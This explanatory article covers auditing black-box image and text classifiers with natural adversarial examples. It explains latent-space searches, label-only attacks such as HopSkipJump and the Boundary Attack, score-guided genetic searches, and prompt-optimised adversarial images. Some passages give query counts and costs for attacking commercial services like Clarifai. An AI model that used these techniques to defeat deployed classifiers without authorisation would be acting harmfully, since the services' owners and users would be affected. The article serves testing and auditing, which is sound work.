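# Using adversarial examples to interpret and audit black-box classifiers without labelled data

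## What can be asked of a classifier when nobody has the right answers?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort emails into spam and not spam, or identify a handwritten mark as one of the ten digits. Developers usually build a classifier with machine learning, by fitting it to many examples, so nobody writes down the rules it uses. The only way to learn how it behaves and how far to trust it is to test it. The standard test is to run it on inputs that people have already sorted correctly and count the mistakes. Often no such inputs exist for the setting where the classifier will be used, or the people who have them will not share them.

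Adversarial examples can still help us learn about a classifier. An adversarial example is an input found by searching for one that makes a classifier change its answer or err. Many early ones were ordinary images with random-looking noise added. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) searched instead for natural adversarial examples, which look like ordinary data. They concluded that these help people interpret a classifier's decisions and evaluate its accuracy, even without labelled training data. These two uses are quite different, and explaining the difference requires some definitions.

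### A digit reader and a folder of scans

Suppose a company sells a service that reads handwritten digits. An auditor can send it an image and get back a digit from 0 to 9. The auditor also has 10,000 scans cut from old paper forms, with no record of which digit each scan shows. The scans have the same format as MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes MNIST as 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a centred digit on a black background.

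The service is a black box, meaning the auditor can query it but cannot see its parameters, its gradients (how its output responds to tiny changes in the input) or its training data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes two levels of such access. With label-only access, the auditor sees just the predicted class. With score access, the auditor also sees a confidence score for each class, such as 0.93 for "5" and 0.04 for "3". If the auditor alters a 5 little by little, label-only access gives "5", "5", "5" and then abruptly "3", while score access shows the score for "5" falling at every step. Neither kind of access reveals whether "5" was the right answer, since a classifier can give a wrong answer a score of 0.93.

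Let f(x) be the class that the classifier predicts for input x, and c(x) the correct class. Accuracy is the probability that f(x) = c(x) when x is drawn at random from the population of inputs one cares about, and the error rate is one minus that. The auditor can find f(x) for any image by querying the classifier, but nothing in the folder gives c(x).

### Finding the boundary, and staying among digits

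The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. An auditor can easily locate a piece of it without labels, starting from one scan that the service classifies as "5" and another that it classifies as "3". Blending the two pixel by pixel in varying proportions gives a path of images from one to the other. The auditor queries the halfway blend, keeps a half of the path whose two ends get different answers, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the change down to about a thousandth of the path.

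The halfway blend looks like two faint digits lying on top of each other. Nobody fills in a form that way, so it is not very interesting that the classifier's answer changes there. This is a general problem with searching through pixel values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible levels of grey, which makes 256^784 possible images, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Nearly all of these images are static. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) repeats a standard argument that pixels picked at random hardly ever form a meaningful picture. The classifier will still return a digit for static, just as a classifier of animal photographs, in an example from Riccio and Tonella, returns some animal for a picture of a car.

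Real digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 pixels would allow. A 5 can be wide or narrow, upright or slanted, in thick or thin ink, with a long or short top bar, and a modest number of such adjustments describes most of its appearance. Published estimates of the number needed for MNIST run from 7 to 13, according to *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), and one model rebuilt the images accurately from only five numbers each. These figures are uncertain. When *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimation methods to the 1s alone, most gave between 8 and 13, but one gave 85.

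A generator is a model that turns a short vector of numbers into an image, and its latent space is the space of all such vectors. Zhao and colleagues trained one on 60,000 MNIST images, using vectors of 64 numbers. The generator produces images from random vectors, a second network (the critic) learns to tell them from real scans, and the generator adjusts until its images are hard to tell from the real ones. After training, nearly any vector should give something digit-like. A small step in latent space should give a slightly different digit, with a thicker stroke or a flatter curve, whereas a small step in pixel space mostly adds specks. An auditor who searches latent space for the decision boundary therefore has a decent chance of finding it between two images that somebody might have written, although generators also produce smudges.

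### Three questions

An auditor can ask three questions about a classifier, each requiring more information than the last. The first is where the prediction changes, which the auditor can answer with queries alone. The second is whether a particular prediction is wrong, which requires the correct class of that image. The third is how often the classifier is wrong, which requires the correct classes for a representative sample of the images the service will receive, or an assumption strong enough to replace them.

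A classifier can have an error close to many of its inputs and still be wrong on few of them, so finding nearby errors does not show how common errors are. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that, for any classifier that is wrong on 1% of strings of n random bits, changing about 1.17√n bits is enough to reach an error from half of all strings. With 10,000 bits, that is 117 changes, or a little over 1% of the string, even though the classifier is 99% accurate. The theorem covers uniformly random bits and, as Diochnos and colleagues point out, does not carry over to photographs or handwriting.

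### What a flip can mean

A flip is a change in the prediction between an input x and its altered version x*, so that f(x*) ≠ f(x). This is the condition that Zhao and colleagues search for, and it says nothing about correctness. Take a scan that in fact shows a 5, the seed from which the search starts. Four things can happen to it, the last of them without any flip:

| Case | Seed: shows / predicted | Altered image: shows / predicted | New prediction differs from the old one? | ...from the seed's correct class? | ...from the altered image's correct class? |
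|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New error | 5 / "5" | 5 / "3" | yes | yes | yes |
| Old error, now corrected | 5 / "3" | 5 / "5" | yes | no | no |
| The digit really changed | 5 / "5" | 3 / "3" | yes | yes | no |
| The digit changed and the prediction did not | 5 / "5" | 3 / "5" | no | no | yes |

The last three columns are the three definitions of a successful adversarial example that Diochnos and colleagues found in use across different papers. Only the last column identifies a true error on the altered image, which means that the image has a correct class and the prediction differs from it. The three definitions agree when the first prediction was right and the alteration didn't change the correct class. An auditor without labels can't check either condition from the query log. If the log shows "5" and then "3", the classifier may have made a new error, or the alteration may have really changed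 the digit.

Zhao and colleagues found that dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet, a small neural network for reading digits, return "3". Whether this is a mistake depends on whether a person would still read the figure as a 5 or would now read it as a 3. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge relying on an "implicit assumption" that small enough changes keep the image in its class, and report that large changes sometimes do not. The assumption can fail for a large share of images. Riccio and Tonella showed people images that a program called Sinvad had made from MNIST 5s by altering latent vectors until the classifier stopped returning "5". Among the images that people could confidently read as some digit, only 58% were still 5s.

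If the correct class stayed the same, a flip means that at least one of the two predictions is wrong. With only two classes, exactly one is wrong, but with ten, both may be. The flip doesn't show which image was misclassified. The alteration may also have destroyed the digit. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) includes a "garbage class" for images that people would not call any digit, and it makes little sense to score a classifier on those.

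A search for flips also misses the table's last row. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and classifiers that training had made too insensitive to small changes still returned "3", an error that involves no flip.

Diochnos and colleagues also worked through a toy problem that can be calculated exactly. Inputs are again random bits. The classifier answers yes only if every bit on a certain list is 1, and the correct rule has the same form but possibly a different list. If the classifier's list has k bits, flipping its answer takes k/2 + 2^(−k) changes on average, whatever the correct rule is, or about ten changes for a list of 20. If the correct list is the same as the classifier's, the classifier is never wrong and no number of changes will produce an error. If the correct list has only two bits, an error is at most three changes away on average. The average distance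 to a flip is about ten in both cases, so an auditor can't use it to tell the perfect classifier from the bad one.

### Where an expected answer can come from

To call a prediction wrong, an auditor has to compare it with an expected answer. Developers who generate test images usually start from a seed image with a known label and assume that the label still applies after they alter the image. Without labelled seeds, the expected answer can come from four other sources.

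- The classifier's own first prediction. This costs one query, and it is what the condition f(x*) ≠ f(x) uses. It inherits every mistake the classifier made on the seed.
- The class that somebody requested from a generator. Some generators accept a class as well as a vector, so the auditor can order a 5 and expect the answer "5". *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this as roughly the inverse of classification, and *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses such a generator to test classifiers on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The expected answer is then only as good as the generator, which may draw a 5 that anyone would read as a 6.
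- Other classifiers. The original version of DeepXplore, a program for generating test images, looked for inputs on which several systems behave differently. If two classifiers disagree about a legible digit, at least one of them is wrong, though the disagreement does not show which. Where they share a mistake, they agree, and nothing shows up.
- A person or a model that looks at the result. Riccio and Tonella had two crowd workers classify each image, with "not a handwritten digit" among the options, and threw out the images on which the two disagreed. People are the nearest thing to c(x) that an auditor is likely to get, but on small, blurry images based on photographs of house numbers the pairs agreed only 68% to 76% of the time, depending on the program that had made the images. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, give the job to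 a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. That is much cheaper, but the model is one more system that can misread a 5.

The model in the work of Chen and colleagues is also used to assess what kind of change took place. For a classifier that detects glasses, removing the glasses should flip the prediction, but altering the eyebrows should not, and a large shift in the prediction after altering them is a fault. A flip alone doesn't show whether the change should have affected the prediction.

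### Which labels are missing

"Without labels" can mean several things, and authors do not always say which. In supervised learning, as NIST describes it, developers train a model on labelled data and then deploy it on new data that has no labels. The company behind the digit service presumably has plenty of training labels. The auditor cannot see them, but would not need them to measure accuracy on the old forms. That would take test labels, the correct digits for the scans in the folder, which the auditor also lacks. The company's training set could not replace them, because a classifier tends to do better on images it trained on than on new ones, and the company's images may look nothing like old forms.

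Generators also need training data. A generator that takes only a vector as input can learn to produce images from unlabelled scans, so the auditor could train one on the folder. A generator that also takes a class normally has to learn from labelled images, so somebody must have labelled data before the auditor can request a 5 and get an image with an expected answer.

Finally, newly generated images have no labels, even when every scan they were made from has one. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives this as the reason researchers usually cannot measure true error on altered inputs directly, and settle for comparing the new prediction with the original input's label.

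Zhao and colleagues used no labels in the search itself, but the classifiers they searched against had been trained on labelled digits. When they wanted to show that the size of the change needed to flip a prediction goes along with accuracy, they measured accuracy on a labelled test set. One of those comparisons used 100 test images, ten of each digit, and choosing them required knowing which digit each image showed.

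## How can queries alone find a realistic input that changes the answer?

For each scan in the folder, the auditor wants the most similar realistic image that gets a different prediction. Zhao and colleagues use a generator and an inverter, a second network that estimates the latent vector of a given scan. A search then generates images from vectors close to that estimate until the prediction changes. Only the search queries the classifier, and it uses only the predicted classes, so label-only access is enough.

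### Training the generator and the inverter

The generator G and its critic C together form a Wasserstein GAN (generative adversarial network). The critic gives every image a number. Training looks for the G that minimises, and the C that maximises, the quantity

E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))]

where x is a real image from the unlabelled data, z is a vector of normally distributed random numbers, and E is an average. Training the critic widens the gap between its average number for real images and its average for generated ones, and training the generator narrows it. If the critic's output could change as steeply as one likes between similar images, the gap could grow without limit, so Zhao and colleagues add a penalty on steepness. With a proper limit on steepness, the widest possible gap measures how far one would have to move the generated images, on average, to turn them into the real ones. This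 is the Wasserstein distance.

A GAN only goes from vectors to images. To search around a particular scan, the auditor also needs to know which vector would produce that scan. Zhao and colleagues train an inverter I for this, a small network on top of the critic's last hidden layer, by minimising

E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · E[L(z, I(G(z)))]

The part before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, which measures how much a real image differs from the copy produced by inverting it to a vector and redrawing it from that vector. The part after the plus sign starts with a random vector, generates an image from it, inverts that image, and measures how far the recovered vector is from the original. The weight λ is 1. L is straight-line distance for images and, for text, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares probability distributions. An inverter trained on reconstruction error alone could map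 scans to vectors unlike any used to train the generator, where a small step might not produce a digit at all. Matching the vectors as well discourages that.

With both networks trained, Zhao and colleagues define the natural adversarial example for x as

x* = G(z*), where z* is the vector z̃ closest to I(x) such that f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

The latent distance Δz is ‖z* − I(x)‖. For a sense of scale, a vector of 64 normally distributed numbers has a length of about 8, and two such vectors are typically about 11 apart.

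Zhao and colleagues use artificial data to show why they measure distance in the latent space rather than the original space. The data lie along a curve, and the classifier's boundary is a horizontal line. In the original space, the nearest point across the line is straight up from x, off the curve, where no data occur. A latent search follows the curve until it crosses the line, and returns a point that could have been in the data.

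### Two search algorithms

The basic algorithm, iterative stochastic search, explores thin shells around the scan's latent vector at growing distances.

1. Query f(x), compute z′ = I(x), and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random vectors at distances between r and r + Δr from z′. Turn each into an image and query the classifier on it.
3. If no prediction differs from f(x), increase r by Δr and go back to step 2.
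4. Otherwise, return the image whose vector is closest to z′.

For images, Zhao and colleagues set N to 5,000 and Δr to 0.01. Searching out to a distance of 1 therefore takes 100 shells and half a million queries.

Zhao and colleagues' faster version, hybrid shrinking search, first draws N vectors at distances between 0 and a generous upper limit. If any of them flips the prediction, the distance of the closest flip becomes the new upper limit, and the next batch is drawn between 0 and that limit. If none does, the lower end of the range moves up to the midpoint, so the next batch samples the outer half more densely. This continues until the range is narrower than Δr. The search then works inwards from the closest flip found in shells of width Δr, starting again from any closer flip, and stops after a set number of consecutive shells without one. They observed that this was about four times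 faster and gave similar results, which is plausible because flips are much more common further out and the search skips most of the inner shells.

### Searching among sentences

Text needs an extra stage because no word lies halfway between "sit" and "stand". Zhao and colleagues borrow a sentence autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns a sentence into a code of 300 numbers and a decoder network turns a code back into a sentence. A generator learns to turn random vectors of 100 numbers into codes that a critic network scores like codes of real sentences, and an inverter learns to turn codes back into vectors. At each step of the search, the generator turns a vector into a code, the decoder turns the code into a sentence, and the classifier labels the sentence.

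They trained these networks on sentences of up to ten words from a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The search alters only the second sentence and draws just 100 samples per shell.

Because vectors vary continuously and sentences don't, each patch of latent space decodes to a single sentence, and the wording changes abruptly from one patch to the next. Zhao and colleagues show samples in which the neighbours of "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" include "A man is playing an acoustic guitar" and "A man is playing with an elephant". An auditor can at least save money by storing the classifier's answers, since many vectors will decode to a sentence that it has already classified.

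Any yes-or-no test of the output can replace the condition f(x*) ≠ f(x). When Zhao and colleagues applied the search to Google Translate, which doesn't output classes, they tested whether a certain German word appeared in the translation.

### How close does random sampling get?

In 64 dimensions, the basic algorithm usually won't return something close to the nearest flip, even though it starts with the nearest shells. The following calculation is original and does not come from Zhao and colleagues.

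Suppose that the decision boundary near a seed is flat and lies at a latent distance of 1, and that every image on the far side gets a different prediction. The nearest flip is then at distance 1. A random step of length r crosses the boundary only if the part of it that points straight at the boundary is longer than 1. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance, so most steps run almost parallel to the boundary. If all directions are equally likely, the share of steps that cross is

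p(r) = ½ B(1 − 1/r²; 31.5, 0.5)

where B is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function for areas on spheres. With 5,000 samples per shell and shells 0.01 thick, this gives:

| Radius | Steps that cross, per million | Chance that the search has found a flip by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0007 | 0.001% |
| 1.9 | 3.4 | 10% |
| 2.0 | 11 | 35% |
| 2.1 | 30 | 75% |
| 2.2 | 71 | 98% |

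The search should first find a flip near radius 2.03, twice as far away as the nearest flip, after about a million queries. Taking ten times as many samples per shell only reduces this radius to about 1.86.

A million queries for one scan would also be expensive. In *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, Na, Ji and Kim (2022) give the price of Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, as $0.001 per query. At that price, the search would cost about $1,000 per scan, or perhaps $250 with the fourfold speed-up.

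So Δz is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest flip, and the bound is looser when less of the surrounding space belongs to other classes. Compare the classifier above with a second one that has ten flat boundaries around the seed, at right angles to one another, each at distance 1.05. Random steps can cross any of the ten, so the search should find a flip at a distance of about 1.95. An auditor comparing Δz would conclude that the second classifier is easier to flip, although its nearest flip is slightly further from the seed.

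Real boundaries are curved, so these figures are only a guide. However, the search overshoots because of the number of dimensions, and it overshoots more with the settings for text. With 100 dimensions and 100 samples per shell, if a flat boundary is at distance 1, the search first crosses it at a radius of around 3.

### Label-only searches in pixel space

Other researchers, also with label-only access, search for flips directly among pixel values and use their queries more efficiently. Plain random sampling would almost never find a flip there. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gives a bound on how often a random step crosses a flat boundary. For a step twice as long as the distance to the boundary, in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the bound works out at less than one in 10^43, whereas the share in 64 dimensions was about one in 90,000. Besides making images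 more realistic, a short latent vector is therefore what allows Zhao and colleagues to search by random sampling.

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts with an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original. Random static is often enough. Each step moves the image sideways at random, keeping its distance from the original, and then slightly towards the original. If the prediction still differs from the original one, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise it returns to the previous image and tries another step. It adjusts its step length so that about half of the sideways moves succeed, which indicates that the boundary between predictions is nearly flat at that scale. On ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, the attack took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge,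 although far fewer were enough to make the change almost invisible.

HopSkipJump, the method of Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, also learns from the queries that the Boundary Attack throws away. It repeats these steps:

1. Bisect the line between the original image and the current flipped image, to find a point almost on the boundary.
2. Take a batch of tiny random steps from that point, 100 at first and more in later rounds. Add up the steps that land on the flipped side and subtract those that don't. The sideways parts mostly cancel, and the total points roughly straight across the boundary.
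3. Move in that direction, halving the length of the move until the image is still flipped, and start again.

On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, HopSkipJump's median distance from the original to the flipped image was 2.46 after 1,000 queries, 1.67 after 5,000 and 1.48 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack's was 6.14, 5.45 and 1.50. The two attacks end up almost equally close on digits, but HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries to get close. On ImageNet's larger photographs, its median distance was still much smaller after 20,000 queries, at 0.84 against 2.71.

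Estimating a direction can find a much closer flip than bisection alone. In the flat latent example, bisecting the line from the seed to the flip at 2.03 would only reduce the distance to about 1.9, because the line points in a poor direction. Taking 1,000 tiny steps around a point on the flat boundary would give a direction good enough to cross it at about 1.05 from the seed, which is nearly the true minimum, with a thousandth of the queries. *Expansion and bisection* can still be useful for finding a starting point. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) uses them that way for tabular data, widening the search until the label changes and then bisecting between the last unchanged point and the first changed one.

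These methods, too, give only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes the answer. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright warn that HopSkipJump can get stuck at a point that is only the closest in its own neighbourhood, and ten runs of the Boundary Attack on one image ended in two different places. A more serious drawback for an auditor is that these methods mostly add specks, which don't show which strokes matter.

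An auditor can run the efficient search in latent space, as Na and colleagues did for faces with a method they call Latent-HSJA. They encode two photographs that the classifier assigns to different people, start at the latent vector of one, and use HopSkipJump to move towards the other while the prediction stays the same. This took about 20,000 queries per pair, including on Clarifai's celebrity recogniser, which covers more than 10,000 people.

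With a small query budget, the latent search did much better than the pixel search. Na and colleagues measured visual difference with LPIPS, a neural network score that is lower for more similar images. Against a gender classifier, the latent search reached 0.066 after 500 queries and the pixel search 0.484, but the two were level after 20,000. Against an identity classifier, the pixel search was ahead after 20,000 queries, with a score of 0.029 compared with 0.049 for the latent search. However, Na and colleagues compared the pixel search's result with the original photograph and the latent search's result with the generator's copy of it, so the latent scores leave out any difference between the photograph and the copy.

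### Does the search always find something?

Both of Zhao and colleagues' algorithms can find an input that changes the answer only if one exists, although the paper describes them as "guaranteed to find an adversary". If they do return one, its distance is, as the paper also says, an upper bound on the distance of the nearest.

Suppose the digit service is broken and returns "5" for every image, so it gets about nine digits in ten wrong. No vector satisfies the condition f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x), so no natural adversarial example exists. The basic algorithm has no limit on its radius, so it will keep sending 5,000 queries per shell forever. The hybrid algorithm stops after enough empty shells, but its last step is to return the closest flip, and it has found none. It also finds none if the nearest flip lies beyond the upper limit that the auditor set at the start.

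The guarantee can also fail for a classifier that works. The basic algorithm moves outwards through latent space and searches each shell only once, so if images with another prediction occupy just a small region, 5,000 samples may all miss it. A classifier could also give the same answer to every image a poor generator produces, even if its answers to real scans vary.

An auditor should therefore set a maximum number of queries and record "no flip found within this radius" as a possible result. OpenAttack, a public toolkit for attacking text classifiers, includes a version of the method that stops at such a limit. For entailment, it tries ten sentences per round, doubles the range if none works, and returns nothing after six failed rounds, or 60 sentences. So few samples in so many dimensions give little evidence of whether a flip is nearby. For its default dataset of film reviews, the toolkit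 passes the sentence once through an autoencoder with some noise and keeps the output if the prediction has changed, with no latent search. Results from this toolkit are therefore poor evidence about how well the original search works.

### When the inverter gets the starting point wrong

The search compares each new prediction with f(x), the prediction for the real scan, but it starts from G(I(x)), the generator's copy of that scan, which can differ from the original. Suppose the auditor's scan shows a 5 with a long top bar and the service returns "5", but the copy has a shorter bar that makes the service return "3". Then nearly every image in the first shell counts as a flip, and the search stops at once and reports a Δz below 0.01. This small value doesn't show that the scan is close to the decision boundary, because the copying changed the prediction and Δz does not include the distance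 between the scan and its copy.

One extra query per scan, on the copy, would show whether copying alone had changed the prediction. Neither published algorithm includes this query, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how often it did. Such changes may have mattered for text. Their average Δz for entailment was between 0.12 and 0.26, depending on the classifier, in a space where a typical vector has a length of about 10. Distances that small could mean that sentences lie very near the boundary, or that copying had already moved some of them across it before the search began.

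Na and colleagues require the classifier to give the same answer for an image and its copy, and they ran their experiments on 100 images that met this condition. The condition makes each Δz meaningful, but it also selects images that the generator copies well, which are probably the more ordinary ones. Auditors who filter their scans this way should report how many they excluded, since the service may struggle most with unusual handwriting.

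To see what the search changed, the auditor should compare the final image with the copy rather than the scan, because the copy can differ from the scan even when its prediction is right. Suppose the scan has a long top bar, but the copy and the final image both have short ones. Comparing the final image with the scan would suggest that the bar's length mattered, even though the search never changed it.

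Better inversion helps up to a point. Zhao and colleagues improved their results by adjusting the inverter's vector for each image while keeping the generator fixed. Na and colleagues advise against finding the vector by such optimisation, because it can overfit badly enough to make the search fail. Their generator takes 9,216 numbers per face, while the digit generator takes 64. With so many numbers to adjust, optimisation can probably find a vector that reproduces a photograph closely but lies in a region where small steps don't produce plausible faces.

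Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the problem by leaving the copy out of the result. They search in the latent space of an autoencoder, work out how the decoded image changes between the starting vector and the new one, and add only that change to the original:

x + G(z) − G(I(x))

When z equals I(x), the last two terms cancel and leave the original image with its original prediction, so copying errors can no longer be mistaken for changes in the prediction. The sum can also produce images that the decoder cannot produce alone. Khine and colleagues prove that for a latent space of k dimensions, the possible changes occupy at most 2k dimensions. Because this is only an upper limit, the search space could be larger than the decoder's, but the proof does not show that it is.

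However, the final image no longer comes from the generator, so nothing ensures that it looks like real data. If the copy's top bar sits two pixels lower than the scan's, shortening the copy's bar removes ink from a place where the scan has none and leaves the scan's bar intact. The method is also designed to make changes hard to see. After 5,000 queries, its untargeted results on photographs scored between 0.992 and 0.996 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 for HopSkipJump in pixel space. Such subtle changes help an attacker go unnoticed, but an auditor wants a change that a person can see and describe.

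### When the generator leaves things out

The search can only return images that the generator can produce. Generators often leave out whole kinds of content, and the omissions aren't apparent from the images they do produce. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared 10,000 generated scenes with 10,000 real ones, using a program that labels every pixel with one of 336 kinds of object. A generator of church scenes produced too few people, cars and fences. When the researchers had it reconstruct photographs containing these objects, it produced the scene without them rather than drawing them badly.

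How much is missing depends on the generator. Bau and colleagues summarised the differences in object areas between generated and real images as a single distance. For bedroom scenes, this distance was 428.4 for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, the type that Zhao and colleagues used, compared with 85.2 and 22.6 for two later designs. Digits are much simpler than bedrooms, so a digit generator probably leaves out less. But Zhao and colleagues report that they had to balance the sizes of the generator, critic and inverter carefully to keep training from collapsing.

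Suppose a few of the old forms contain 7s with a bar through the stem, but the generator has learned only plain 7s. The inverter will turn a barred 7 into a plain one, and the search will explore only plain 7s. If the service reads barred 7s as "2" whenever the bar is slightly low, the search cannot find that error. It will return a more distant flip among plain 7s, so Δz will be too large and the image will point the auditor to the wrong feature. If the generator draws smudges as well as digits, the prediction may flip on a smudge close to the scan, making Δz too small.

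The generator's training data affects which classes the search can reach. Na and colleagues sent randomly generated faces to a classifier trained to recognise 307 people. The first 1,000 faces produced 242 of the 307 names when the generator was trained on the same collection of photographs as the classifier, and 183 when it was trained on a different collection. After 80,000 faces the totals were 307 and 305, but the classifier gave a score above 90% at least once for 274 people with the matching generator, compared with 200 with the other.

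The company's training data is hidden from the auditor of the digit service, but the old forms are better for training the generator anyway, because they are the images the service will have to read. A second generator trained on the same scans would have a differently arranged latent space and so give different values of Δz, even for an unchanged classifier. Comparing two classifiers by Δz therefore requires the same generator, inverter, scans and number of samples per shell for both.

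## How do later methods use confidence scores and written instructions to guide the search?

In the random search used by Zhao and colleagues, an auditor learns almost nothing from a query unless the prediction changes. If the classifier also returns confidence scores, the auditor can learn from every query, because the scores show whether an alteration has moved the image closer to a different prediction. Later methods use these scores to change the prediction in a few thousand queries, or even a dozen. Some also search over written instructions, such as "in heavy fog", instead of latent vectors.

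### The margin

The usual guide is the margin, which is the score of the expected class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = s_e(x) − max s_i(x), with the maximum taken over all classes i other than e

Here s_i(x) is the classifier's score for class i, and e is the expected class. If the digit service scores a scan 0.93 for "5" and 0.04 for "3", the next-highest class, the margin is 0.89. If a flatter top bar changes these scores to 0.70 and 0.25, the margin falls to 0.45. A negative margin means another class scores higher than the expected one, so the search tries to push the margin below zero.

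The margin gives no guidance where the scores don't vary. If a service rounds its scores and returns 1.00 for nearly every scan, small alterations all look equally useless.

### A genetic search over latent vectors

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) uses the margin to guide a genetic algorithm that searches over latent vectors. The algorithm repeatedly keeps the best vectors, recombines them and adds random changes.

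1. Generate an image from a seed vector and query the classifier. If the prediction isn't the expected class, discard the seed.
2. Make 25 variants of the seed vector z by adding noise, z + δε, where ε is a vector of normally distributed random numbers and δ is the step size.
3. Generate an image from each vector and compute its margin. If the lowest margin is negative, return that image and stop.
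4. Keep the ten vectors with the lowest margins.
5. If the lowest margin has not improved since the previous round, double δ. Otherwise, reset δ to its initial value.
6. Make 15 new vectors. For each one, pick two of the ten survivors, cut both at the same random position, and join the first part of one to the second part of the other. Add noise as in step 2, and pull any number outside the range seen during the generator's training back into it.
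7. Go back to step 3, for up to 250 rounds.

The search's success depends heavily on the initial step size. With a GAN trained on MNIST and a step of a thousandth of the range of latent values, the search found a misclassified image from 97% of usable seeds, after an average of 107 rounds, or about 2,700 queries. With a step ten times smaller, it succeeded for only 8%. With a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise from random static in stages, the search needed only 27 rounds at the larger step, but each image took almost a second to generate, versus less than a millisecond with the GAN.

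At Clarifai's price, the genetic search's 2,700 queries would cost $2.70, compared with about $1,000 for the random search. But the random search looks for the nearest image that changes the classifier's label, while the genetic search returns the first misclassified image it finds, which may be far from the seed. People who looked at these images often saw a digit other than the expected one, or no digit at all.

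The GAN and diffusion searches start from random vectors, so they need no inverter and avoid its copying errors. However, their results are about generated digits rather than the scans in the auditor's folder.

### Ordering a class from the generator

Calculating the margin requires an expected class, but a random vector has no label. Maryam and colleagues therefore specify which class the generator should produce and use that as the expected class, an approach that Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) had used in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. If the generator always produces the specified class, any other prediction by the classifier is a true error.

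Song, Shu and colleagues used the classifier's gradients in their search, so their method wasn't black-box. They looked for a generator input that stayed near a random starting vector and produced an image that the classifier got wrong but a second classifier, trained with the generator, still assigned to the requested class.

The generator often produced images that didn't show the requested digit. Song, Shu and colleagues attacked two digit classifiers, using 1,000 generated images per digit for each classifier, and showed every image to five crowd workers. The majority saw the requested digit in 87% of the images for one classifier and 89% for the other. The figure was about 96% for 8s in both cases, but only 48% and 57% for 1s. The workers were reliable, since their majority votes on real MNIST digits matched the labels 99.6% of the time. About half of the apparent classifier errors on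 1s were therefore generator errors.

Even a good generator can cause this problem, because the search keeps only the images that the classifier doesn't label as requested. Suppose an auditor requests 10,000 images of a 5, and the generator draws a 6 in 1% of them. If the classifier labels every 6 correctly and mislabels 1% of the real 5s, the search will keep 99 true errors and 100 correctly labelled 6s, so about half of the findings will be false.

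Researchers often use the classifier under test to filter out failed images. Maryam and colleagues do so in their first step, and *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* does the same for ImageNet classes and road scenes. This removes images that show the wrong thing, but it also removes images that show the right thing and are misclassified, which are the ones the auditor is looking for. With the diffusion model, Maryam and colleagues discarded 13 of 100 requested digits. The classifier had been right on 99.46% of its training images, so most of the 13 were probably bad drawings. An auditor could quickly check by looking at them.

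The search can also use scores to choose which class to move towards. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, generate an image of the requested class and note which other classes get the highest scores. They then mix the image's latent vector with one for a rival class, and use bisection to find the smallest share of the rival that flips the prediction. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) likewise moves each seed towards anchor points from other classes. Mixing can change the true class of the image, for example by turning a 5 into a 3. Human reviewers accepted only 11 of 25 of Merabishvili and colleagues' MNIST images as plausible members of their class. When the method first moved every vector 40% of the way towards the average vector, which makes images more typical and less varied, reviewers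 accepted 20 of 25.

### Searching over the words of a prompt

A prompt for a text-to-image model can specify much more than the class. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) write prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator, using a template with slots for the number of animals, their colour, appearance and posture, the background, the weather and the viewing angle. The animal's name stays fixed and is the expected answer. A genetic algorithm recombines the other words over eight generations, and after each generation it removes two of the worst prompt's words from the vocabulary.

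The algorithm ranks prompts by the share of their images that the classifier gets wrong. This works when the classifier returns only labels, because the share across several images can rise gradually even though each answer is only right or wrong.

A classifier that was more than 98% accurate on photographs of ten animals misclassified 1.0% of the images generated from plain prompts such as "generate an image of dog". It misclassified 29.3% of the images from prompts made with random words from the template, and 85.7% of those from the optimised prompts. The result for random prompts shows that unusual scenes cause many errors even without a search.

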